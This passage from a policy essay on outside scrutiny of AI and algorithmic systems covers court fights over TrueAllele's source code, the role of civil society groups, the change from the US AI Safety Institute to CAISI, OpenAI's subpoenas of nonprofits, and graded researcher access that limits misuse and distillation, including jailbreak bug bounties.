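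Earlier disputes over TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program used in criminal trials, show how hard it can be to independently check a company's claims about its product. A California court refused to give a defendant the source code, partly because published articles already described the method. A New Jersey court later granted access in another case, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies that supported it. The defence could also point to a similar program, whose code contained a design choice that overestimated the likelihood of guilt. Experts found that flaw only because an earlier court had ordered disclosure. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code.

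Judges can sometimes order partial access to a model. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If the company won't hand over the model, the parents' expert might test it under supervision and read the company's internal test results. This is a sensible compromise if the company still has the right version. Developers update and retire models, so a judge should order the company to preserve the relevant version as soon as the case begins.

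### What civil society groups add

Technical evaluators can show what a model is able to do, but they often don't know what happened to the people who used it. Civil society groups hear from those people and can notice patterns in their experiences, which can be useful evidence even when the groups have no access to the technology. When two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm for discrimination, they cited a survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. The survey couldn't show whether State Farm's automated tools were responsible, but it gave the court a reason to examine the claim.

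Groups can also help injured people go to court. An evaluator who finds a flaw usually lacks standing (the legal right to sue) because the flaw hasn't harmed them. People who were harmed may have standing but lack money and expert help. Advocacy groups can provide some of both, and can publicise the problem so that other victims come forward.

Independent researchers and civil society groups now have a smaller role in the American government's work on AI safety. When the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it described the new centre as "industry's primary point of contact". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this with the old institute's mission to work with academia and civil society as well. Oduro works for Data & Society, which lost influence through the change.

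Oduro also says the problem began under President Biden. At a workshop in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology. She asked them to address civil society's concerns in all the working groups, because bias affects many areas of AI. They didn't, and the group on society and technology became one on safety and security.

A small testing centre can reasonably concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, but people with evidence of discrimination or harm to children then need somewhere else in government to take it. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal would guarantee a public interest group a role. Without that guarantee, civil society groups may be limited to consultation, as most were when experts drafted the EU's code.

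Some groups have also come under legal pressure from AI companies. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that supported California's SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages, including those about the bill.

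Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode's brief supporting Musk's side raised questions about who was funding the group. Encode said Musk was not funding it. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about links to Musk, since Encode had intervened in the case. Its request for messages about a state safety bill is much harder to justify. Answering a subpoena takes time and legal help, which may strain a small nonprofit even if it has nothing to hide.

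### Misuse, copying and graded access

Developers have good reasons not to give every self-described researcher unrestricted access. Someone who wants to build a weapon may send a model the same requests as someone testing its safeguards. A competitor could also collect a model's answers to many questions and use them to train its own model, a method called distillation. Deeper access can make copying easier because, for example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words reveal more than the single word it outputs.

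Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would protect only people who follow its rules, so a criminal couldn't escape punishment by claiming to be a researcher. This answers the legal worry better than the practical one, because punishing someone later doesn't undo the release of dangerous instructions. They acknowledge that others may weigh the risks differently and that the question needs more evidence.

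Companies already restrict the most dangerous tests more tightly than others. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 and gives its harmful biology questions only to accepted participants. According to the forum essay on bug bounties, Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's earlier biology bounty required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

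It makes sense to keep the answers to those questions secret, but participants should be free to publish that a safeguard failed and how long the company took to fix it. An independent body could choose the participants, as the Digital Services Coordinator does under Article 40.

Developers could deal with copying by limiting how many questions a registered researcher can ask. A study of the drama exercise might need a few thousand, while copying a leading model would probably take far more. Nobody should need special approval to check what a chatbot tells a 14-year-old, but researchers who needed a higher limit could explain why.
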